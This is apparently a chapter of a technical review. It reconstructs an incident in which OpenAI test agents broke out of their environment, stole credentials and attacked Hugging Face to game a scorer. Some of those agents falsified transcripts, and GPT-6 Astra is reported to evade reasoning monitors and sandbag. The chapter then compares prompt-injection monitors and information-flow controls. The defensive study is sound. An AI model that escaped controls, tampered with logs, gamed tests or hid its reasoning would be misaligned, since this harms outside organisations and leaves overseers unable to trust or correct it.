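The incidents are still good evidence of how quickly people recognise harmful activity by AI agents and which records they need to reconstruct it, but they reveal little about how visible a prompt injection would be. OpenAI's agents scanned networks, stole credentials and ran commands on other companies' servers. Conventional tools look for all of these actions, but Maria's assistant in the invoice example took none of them.

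The resemblance is closer in one respect, because text that the agents read while working helped to redirect them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists messages from other agents among the causes of the behaviour. But those other agents were also part of the tests, and many of the agents that found the messages were already looking for ways to cheat.

### The Hugging Face intrusion in four dates

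The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit weaknesses in software. Their environments had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. They found ways to use the store to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

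The table separates the agents' earlier compromise of the package store from the attack on Hugging Face. A signal here means an alert or a staff member's observation.

| | OpenAI: package store | OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful act | 26 June: agents obtain administrator access | 11 July: agents obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server | 11 July: the same act |
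| First recorded signal | 27 June: alert about network scanning | 19 July: alert about unusual requests inside OpenAI | 11–13 July: alerts from several tools |
| Recognition | 5 July: responders find the administrator-level compromise | 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | By 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off access |
| Reconstruction | August: technical report | August: technical report and outside review | 16 July: first findings; 27 July: detailed timeline |

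The first column could also start in May. On 26 May, agents in a training run created a Hugging Face repository using credentials that other people had accidentally made public. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity on Hugging Face was connected to the July intrusion.

### OpenAI's alerts before the intrusion

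The 27 June alert was for a port sweep, an automated search for network services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using the package store to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The monitoring tool had therefore detected real misconduct, and the responders had identified which agents were responsible but misjudged how serious the misconduct was. They may have done so because network scanning is less surprising from agents whose task is to attack software. The responders seem to have mistaken a real warning for one of Tsegai and colleagues' "benign triggers".

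The agents kept using the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. A second alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials.

The leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

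The next alert OpenAI describes came on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. In the meantime, the agents wrote out their reasoning (their chain of thought), often very explicitly. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read such reasoning, but had used them mainly on its internal coding agents, not on research tests like this one.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-positive rate. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and the one they received on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

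### Hugging Face's alerts

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and records so that staff can concentrate on the few that matter. Its first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credits this system with finding the intrusion by connecting several signals.

The company's later report was more critical. According to a summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools, including the SIEM, had produced signals, but the alerts had too low a priority, so nobody pieced them together while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the system connected the signals only after the agents had spent a long time inside.

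The agents obtained the first secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was nearly 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

A fairly slow response could still have limited the harm. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, about 11 and a half hours after obtaining the first secrets. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. The typical delays described earlier, from exporting an event to finishing an investigation, add up to more than three hours. If the first theft had set off an alert and someone had investigated it at that pace, Hugging Face could have revoked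 the stolen credentials before the agents ran any commands on its servers.

### How the two companies discovered they had the same incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had carried it out but not which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts associated with the package store. OpenAI's list of events shows how much the agents did before responders began stopping the tests:

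- At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.
- At 15:59, they gained full control of the server beneath one of the store's containers.
- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs.

The alert was correct and came more than two and a half hours before the agents stole the secrets, but the response took about five and a half hours. The intrusion was into OpenAI's own systems, and nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.

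On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same when it received the news about the credentials.

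This was nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face and a week after they had lost access. Hugging Face had logs of the damage but didn't know who had caused it, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but hadn't connected them with Hugging Face.

The request identifiers proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* might not have helped Hugging Face find the company responsible, because the agents used other people's credentials and sent much of their traffic through outside services.

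### Reconstructing about 17,600 actions

Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that Hugging Face later corrected its description of how long the attack lasted. The recovered activity covered about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face.

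The investigators combined two kinds of records. The first was a set of the agents' own logs, left on an outside server that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face copied some of these logs while it was stopping the attack. The second was Hugging Face's logs from its data-processing servers and its API. The investigators matched the agents' logs to the commands the agents had run, then compared them with Hugging Face's logs.

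Hugging Face would have had a much less complete account without the outside server. According to noze's daily figures, about 4,900 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems, so the company's own logs could have contained few of them. An organisation that investigates its own agent is in a better position, provided it logged the content of the agent's actions.

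Even the records Hugging Face did have were hard to read, because the agents had compressed, encrypted and split up much of their traffic. Noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the taken secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding and reproducing the key. An injected agent can obscure its traffic in a similar way on a smaller scale, as in the ShadowLeak demonstration.

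The investigators also had to work out which of the attempted actions had succeeded. Most had failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told the magazine that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud service with a setting that only simulates the action. A list of commands without their settings and results would have made the damage look much worse than it was.

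According to the final account, the agents had read only five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to ExploitGym and a similar test, and an internal database. Network traffic records ruled out a bulk copy of the database, noze reports.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the logs and says that this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

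The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. An investigator of a prompt injection could run into the same problem, since the relevant log contains the attacker's instructions.

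### What the agents' transcripts added

OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the agents' transcripts. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They also received a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

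About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In nine of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, an agent received work that originated with one coordinating agent. Tracing an action back to the message that prompted it is much like finding the injection point after a prompt injection.

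The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack, because they recorded the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face could tell from the agents' actions which files they had opened, and had inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

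The transcripts were incomplete. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and searched in them for the action that had written each message. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' working environments reset.

The transcripts also had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Their order of events is probably sound, but relying on their estimates for intervals of a few minutes would be risky.

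More seriously, some agents had tampered with the record. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. These agents had replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so the transcript listed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's discovery of the false results in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. The two accounts may partly describe different things. METR found no case in which an agent had rewritten an earlier entry, and the steps an agent took to prepare a false tool call remained in its transcript.

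All the falsified calls that METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But METR can't rule out that it missed more skilful falsifications. AgentTracer assumes that nobody has altered the log, but an agent that can break out of its working environment may therefore be able to alter it.

The researchers could not read all of this material themselves, because most of the transcripts were extremely long. They used about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them. As at Hugging Face, safety filters interfered with the analysis at first, but OpenAI could switch them off.

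The analysis agents made errors that took the researchers some time to catch. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had deliberately misled the researchers. Hugging Face used a different model, but its reconstruction also depended on AI analysis and could contain similar errors.

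### Cases discovered months later

Anthropic's incidents took longer to come to light. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April, at least three months earlier. OpenAI learned in August of unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal that had occurred on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier, so a log kept for only 30 days would already have expired.

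### Could existing detection rules have caught the intrusion?

Hugging Face's disclosure might give the impression that attacks by AI agents require entirely new detection tools. Elastic disagrees in a post that matches each stage of the intrusion with detection rules it already sells. The agents may have been new, but they used familiar techniques. Elastic recommends concentrating on four outcomes:

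- A server program that processes data starts a command shell or downloads a file.
- A program collects passwords or other credentials.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way.
- A new or AI-related program connects to an unusual destination.

Elastic lists 22 detection rules for the use of stolen credentials on cloud services alone. It has a commercial interest in this argument, and it doesn't claim that its rules cover everything the agents tried. Its demonstration used public reports and invented data, so it can't show how early the rules would have raised an alert on Hugging Face's systems or how many false alarms they would have produced.

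The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues that traditional detection and response tools struggle with attacks by AI agents. It recommends watching for signs of automation, such as repeated actions and many activities at once. Elastic lists similar signs, including retrying an action that has already succeeded, but recommends using them only as supporting evidence, not as reasons to block an action.

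The events at both companies support Elastic's claim that conventional rules can detect such an attack. A port sweep set off OpenAI's first alert, and several of Hugging Face's existing tools produced signals during the intrusion. The events also support the Alliance's concern about response, because OpenAI's staff allowed the test to continue and Hugging Face didn't connect its signals soon enough. More rules would have produced more alerts for the same people to judge. Elastic recognises this problem and offers a product that uses a language model to combine related alerts.

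## How can a monitor judge an agent's actions while it is running?

A monitor can stop a harmful action if the agent's software holds each tool call until the monitor has checked it. The speed of the attack then matters much less. In the invoice example, the agent emailed the supplier file ten seconds after the hidden text arrived, but if the software had held the email, the monitor could have taken as long as it needed to check it. Telling whether a call serves the user or an attacker remains difficult, and four monitor designs use different evidence to decide.

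| Design | What it reads | How it decides | When it can first intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Emails, web pages and other incoming text | Does the text resemble an injected instruction? | Before the text reaches the model |
| Request check | The user's request and the proposed tool call | Does the request authorise the call? | Before the tool runs |
| Sequence detector | Tool calls with their inputs and results | Does the run resemble earlier, normal runs? | After the first unusual call |
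| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning, usually with its tool calls | Has the model taken up a different goal? | While the model is still reasoning |

To hold calls, a monitor normally has to run inside the agent's application or at the model provider, because log feeds arrive too late. Some feeds also leave out the reasoning that the last design needs.

### Classifiers that scan incoming text

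*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes a set of open-source monitoring tools that Meta uses for its own agents. One tool, PromptGuard 2, is a classifier with 86 million parameters, far smaller than the models that run agents. It scores user prompts and tool results for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions. If the score is above a threshold, the application can drop the text before the agent's model receives it. Checking 512 tokens takes about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

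The previous version of Meta's classifier was designed to flag any text that might divert an agent from its task. It raised too many false alarms, because a classifier that reads only the text can't take into account what the user wanted. Meta therefore limited the new version to flagging explicit attempts to override the agent's instructions. In a private Meta test, the share of English attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

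That test consisted of direct attempts to override a model, and such attempts tend to contain recognisable phrases. The hidden paragraph in Maria's email is an ordinary instruction to send a file, so PromptGuard 2 might well miss it, as Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email.

Dropping an email that was correctly flagged could also remove information the user needs. The Brightwater email contained a real invoice for £620, which would then be missing from Maria's summary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that instead responds to a suspicious tool result by adding a warning to distrust the text and return to what the user asked for. The agent can still use the rest of the document, but it also reads the attacker's text.

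### Checking each call against the user's request

The second design can work without recognising the attacker's text at all. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, describes a monitor that makes a plan from the user's request and checks the agent's calls against it:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model receives the request and the list of available tools. It writes a plan that lists the tools the task should need, any necessary order, and limits on their inputs where the request determines them, such as a named recipient.
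2. Ordinary program code compares each tool call with the plan. It involves no language model and takes about six millionths of a second.
3. In one version, calls that only read the user's own data skip the check, because the harm comes when the agent changes or sends something.
4. A reasoning model can review the calls that fail. It receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results, so hostile text in a document can't reach it directly.

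In simplified form, a call to tool *t* with inputs *x* passes if the plan contains a step *v* for which all three of these conditions hold:

- the agent has completed the steps that must come before *v*
- *t* is one of the tools allowed for *v*
- *x* satisfies the limits for *v*

An injection can't add a step to the plan, because the plan exists before the agent reads any outside text. Shavit's monitor makes its comparison in time to withhold the call, whereas AgentTracer makes a similar comparison after an attack.

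Maria asked her assistant to summarise the week's invoices. A plan would include searching and reading mail, and perhaps opening invoice files. The table shows her session under the version that does not check local reads.

| Time | Tool call | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:04 | search_mail | Allow: reads Maria's own mail |
| 09:14:07 and 09:14:09 | read_mail, twice | Allow: reads Maria's own mail |
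| 09:14:14 | open_file, supplier-accounts.xlsx | Allow: reads the firm's own file |
| 09:14:19 | send_mail, to the "records" address | Block: the plan contains no step for sending mail |

The assistant reads the hidden paragraph and opens the supplier file, but the file never leaves the firm. The monitor's record would also be a useful alert, since it would include the blocked recipient and the reason for the block.

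If Maria had also asked the assistant to send the file to her new bookkeeper, the plan would allow send_mail only to the bookkeeper's address, and an email to the "records" address would be blocked. But the request "Deal with this week's supplier emails" names no recipient or document. A plan that lets the assistant reply to anyone would let the attack through, while a plan without send_mail would block the replies Maria wants. In Shavit's tests, 61% of plan steps placed no limit on the tool's inputs.

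For such requests, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) sets a limit much like AgentTracer's. Outside text may fill in details of something the user has authorised, but it may not expand that authority. If Maria asks the assistant to acknowledge each invoice, a supplier's email can provide the reply address, but it can't authorise the assistant to attach the supplier file.

*AttriGuard* (2026) compares the main agent's proposed action with the actions of a second, "shadow" agent instead of with a plan. A language model allows the proposed action if it is similar to something the shadow agent did. The model can also allow a different action that is clearly a logical step in the user's task. Its instructions define anything the shadow agent did as harmless, so an attack that misled both agents in the same way would pass.

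Claude Code's auto mode also includes a request check. Its classifier, which is a language model, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the results to keep injected text away from the classifier, and the explanations to prevent the agent from influencing its decision with arguments for approval. As a result, if the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

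### Learning what normal runs look like

A detector can also learn from an agent's past behaviour. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) calls this execution anomaly detection and separates it from diagnosis, because the detector finds departures from normal or expected behaviour but doesn't explain them.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds such a detector from the logs of a gateway, a program that passes messages between an agent and its tools. The logs contain each tool's inputs and outputs in order, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning. One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. In normal runs it records the symptoms, analyses them and then contacts a department, and TraceAegis learns this order from those runs. TraceAegis also divides the runs into short sequences, and a language model summarises when each one is appropriate, for example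 that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis then checks whether each new run follows a familiar order of steps and meets the conditions for them. An agent that contacts a department before recording any symptoms fails the order check. If it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, it follows a familiar order but does not meet the condition.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that handles a company's purchase requests, with 300 abnormal runs for each. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, it caught 96% of the abnormal runs at the hospital and 93% at the company. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless runs at the hospital and 7% at the company. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it wrongly flagged far more of the harmless hospital runs, about 36%.

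In another test, a technology company's security staff attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. A hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks that disturbed the agent's normal sequence. This result covers only attacks, so it gives no false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues classify TraceAegis as a method that examines finished runs, so an application would have to repeat the check after every call to prevent harm.

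This method suits the hospital agent and the vulnerability scanner because both follow a fixed routine. Maria's assistant does not, so the order of its calls would reveal little. A learned condition might still help if the firm had only ever sent the supplier file to its accountant.

Detectors based on simpler statistics have done worse. Shavit built one that measures how often an agent uses each tool, how varied the inputs are and the time between calls. In simulated sessions of 20 to 30 tasks, different versions caught 7% to 12% of an attacker's calls at a false-positive rate of 5%. At the same rate, the comparison with the user's request caught 76%. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions another detector, tested on 35,000 synthetic runs, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

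### Reading the model's reasoning

AlignmentCheck, another tool in LlamaFirewall, uses a large language model to check whether the agent's reasoning and tool calls still serve the user's goal. If AlignmentCheck flags a problem, the application can stop the session. In Meta's own test, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that it caught more than 80% of diverted runs and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless ones.

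This design could give a useful warning only if the reasoning shows what the agent will do before it acts. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tested this by replaying tasks up to the moment when an agent first received an injection, then letting the agent continue from there several times. If every repeat ended the same way, the outcome was already fixed when the injection arrived.

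For a starting point *s*, let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the agent follows the injection, and let *y* be the share of all runs in which it does. The share of the variation in outcomes that is fixed at the start is:

*V* = variance of *p*(*s*) / (*y* × (1 − *y*))

*V* is the share of the variation in whether an agent follows an injection that is fixed by its starting point. It is 1 if the agent always or never follows the injection from any given starting point, and 0 if every starting point is equally risky. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, *V* was 0.91 when the model acted without written reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. No monitor that reads only the incoming text can predict the remaining variation. On banking tasks, *V* rose from 0.66 at the start of the model's reasoning to 0.78 after 30% of it and 0.87 after 70%.

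When the researchers held the first part of an agent's written reasoning fixed, they changed what the agent was likely to do next, so the reasoning affects the action and does not only explain it afterwards. Reasoning did not always make agents safer. It lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some monitors make better use of the agent's reasoning than others. Jia and colleagues took pairs of runs from the same starting point, where the agent followed an injected instruction in one run and resisted it in the other. They measured how often a monitor gave the first run a higher risk score; guessing would score 0.50. With 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks, the best achievable score was about 0.78, but GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek without reasoning scored close to 0.50. Stronger monitors, including GPT-5 and Claude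 Opus 4.8, came much closer to the best achievable score. The researchers told all of these monitors what the injected instruction was, which a monitor in real use would not know.

An agent's recorded reasoning may not reveal the cause of its actions. In one case, a banking agent received an injected instruction to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had searched for a bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear, but it had not mentioned a password or the injected text. It then changed the password, and it did the same in all four reruns from that point. Every monitor that read the reasoning had rated the risk close to zero.

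An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an agent obeyed an injection because its reasoning mentions it. In nearly half of the banking runs where the agent resisted the injection, the agent discussed it in its reasoning. Finding the attacker's instruction there shows that the agent noticed it, but the investigator needs the later steps to tell whether the agent obeyed.

Jia and colleagues had more success when they simulated what the agent would do next. They generated four continuations of its unfinished reasoning and asked GPT-5 to judge the resulting tool calls. This method came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the best achievable score, even though GPT-5 did not know the injected instruction. But each check requires four extra runs of the agent, and tasks with several steps also need a safe copy of the systems the agent uses.

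#### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

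The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes Astra's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI could still say that models almost always failed to control their reasoning deliberately.

OpenAI says the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. An agent that mistakes an attacker's text for its user's wishes may have no reason to hide anything. However, the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* also reports a decrease in OpenAI's standard tests. A monitor for prompt injection could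 therefore have less evidence to use even when the agent is not trying to evade it.

### Results in controlled tests

Researchers have tested three of the designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking systems. The attackers' instructions appear in the results of the agent's tools. The table gives the attack success rate and the share of tasks agents complete without an attack, before and after adding each monitor. The false alarm figures are calculated from the drop in completed tasks.

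| Monitor | Attack success | Tasks completed | Completed tasks wrongly flagged | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 17.6% → 7.5% | 47.7% → 47.0% | 2% | 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens |
| AlignmentCheck | 17.6% → 2.9% | 47.7% → 43.1% | 10% | Significantly longer |
| PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck | 17.6% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 42.7% | 11% | Both of the above |
| Shavit's monitor, all checks | 45.7% → 2.0% | 67.1% → 41.7% | 38% | 3.6 seconds per task, then microseconds per call |
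| Shavit's monitor, no order check, local reads skipped | 45.7% → 4.3% | 67.1% → 48.7% | 27% | The same |

The first three rows come from recordings of ten models, and the last two from recordings of one older model, GPT-4o. The two evaluations also define success differently. Chennabasappa and colleagues count an attack as stopped if a monitor flags it at any point in the recording, which could be after the harm is done. Shavit counts it only if the monitor flags the first call that could do damage. If the count also includes harmless lookups that come before that call, the full version of his monitor let through 3.3%.

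Shavit's monitor stops most attacks but also interrupts a lot of legitimate work. The reasoning model that reviews failed calls reduces these interruptions slightly. In the version without the order check, it lowered the share of harmless tasks with a flagged call from 27.6% to 21.1% in one set of plans, and it approved none of the 226 harmful calls it reviewed. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

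A simpler defence, in which a language model chooses the permitted tools before the agent starts, let 6.5% of attacks through without reducing the number of completed tasks. Shavit does not claim that his monitor is better overall. He calculated his figures on the assumption that an agent gives up once an action is blocked. A real agent might look for another way to reach the attacker's goal, or find another way to finish the user's task.

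He also tried to test the monitor with a newer agent, based on GPT-5.2. Even without a monitor, the agent followed none of the injections in 20 runs, so there was nothing for the monitor to prevent.

The same difficulty affects *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 injections, each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode or other safeguards, so the test is weak evidence about the monitor. The effect was clearer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.0% with full access and 5.8% in a mode that automatically reviews the agent's actions. OpenAI has since changed that mode.

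Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Apollo had not shared with Anthropic.

In another study, 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the commands still got through. He wants more independent tests, particularly of attacks whose harmful step looks like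 a normal part of the user's task.

An outside test reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* produced much worse figures. Researchers gave Claude Code 128 system-administration requests that differed in how specific and how risky they were. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that the researchers considered unauthorised and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. The classifier never received 93 of the 253 actions, but it also missed 70% of the unauthorised ones it did receive. The test covered only four kinds of task and used another Claude model to label the actions, with some human checking. It concerned agents that go beyond vague requests, not prompt injection. Still, the result suggests that a monitor's success depends heavily on how clearly people say what they want.

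### Attackers who adapt, and monitors as one layer

Attackers who know which detector they face and adapt to it often defeat it. Most of the results above come from fixed sets of attacks, so they may overstate how well the monitors would do against adaptive attackers.

Defenders reply that a monitor need only be one layer of protection. Ramin Farassat of Menlo Security, which sells protection for AI agents, says in SiliconANGLE's *Prompt injection technology in focus for Menlo Security* (2026) that no single technology will stop every prompt injection, and recommends using detection alongside other tools. OpenAI treats the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. In the talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine, Ariel Fogel wanted live monitoring combined with automatic containment.

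Layering monitors helps most when they miss different attacks. On AgentDojo, PromptGuard 2 let through 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their misses had been unrelated, the two together would have let through about 7%, for an attack success rate of 1.2%. The measured rate was 1.8%, so attacks that evaded one monitor were more likely to evade the other. The combination was still clearly better than either monitor alone, though it raised slightly more false alarms.

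### Evidence from real use

Claude Code's auto mode is one example of a monitor used outside a benchmark. It lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions that the first flags.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The quick stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the full process only 0.4%. But the second stage also released some dangerous calls, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in the missed cases, the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

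In a session with 100 checked calls, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would give about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, if errors were independent. Auto mode returns each refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it prompts the user. This makes a false alarm far less disruptive than it would be if each alert ended the session or sent an analyst to investigate.

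Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

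OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews sessions only after they end, but IT Brief UK reports that faster reviews could eventually let the monitor check actions before the agent takes them. With Astra, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to all customer sessions in which the model uses tools, but its announcement gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate.

None of these figures from real use measures how many prompt injections a monitor stopped. The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test came from agents that overstepped while trying to help their users.

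## Which safeguards work without recognising the attack?

A company can restrict what an agent may do after it has read text from outsiders, whether or not that text is hostile. An injection may still fool the agent, but the harmful tool call fails. The log then records the tool, the target and the rule that the call broke, whereas a classifier provides only a score for how suspicious some text looks.

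### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, the most thorough of these safeguards, labels data by origin and sensitivity and uses the labels to decide where the data may go and what it may influence. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it.

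Anything derived from several sources gets the stricter label of each kind. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*:

- *z* is untrusted if *x* or *y* is untrusted
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), which means only people who may read both

It is hard to tell which parts of the input a model used, so by default the software assumes that each output depends on everything the model has read.

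The software checks the labels before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule for tools that send data. The rule requires that the agent had read only trusted data when it chose the call, or that every recipient is on the data's list of readers, or both.

The table applies this rule to the invoice example, assuming that all incoming email is untrusted and that only Maria may read the supplier file.

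| Time | Tool call | Label of the result | Label of everything read so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | read_mail, Harlow Timber | Untrusted; Maria and Harlow | Untrusted; Maria and Harlow |
| 09:14:09 | read_mail, Brightwater | Untrusted; Maria and Brightwater | Untrusted; Maria |
| 09:14:14 | open_file, supplier-accounts.xlsx | Trusted; Maria | Untrusted; Maria |
| 09:14:19 | send_mail, to the "records" address | Refused | Untrusted; Maria |

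The email to the "records" address fails both conditions. The software did not need to detect the white text, and an honest email from Brightwater would have produced the same labels. The hidden paragraph contained nothing confidential, but it influenced what the assistant did with the supplier file. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes the same point about tool use in general, that harm can come from influence as well as content.

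Labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without asking.

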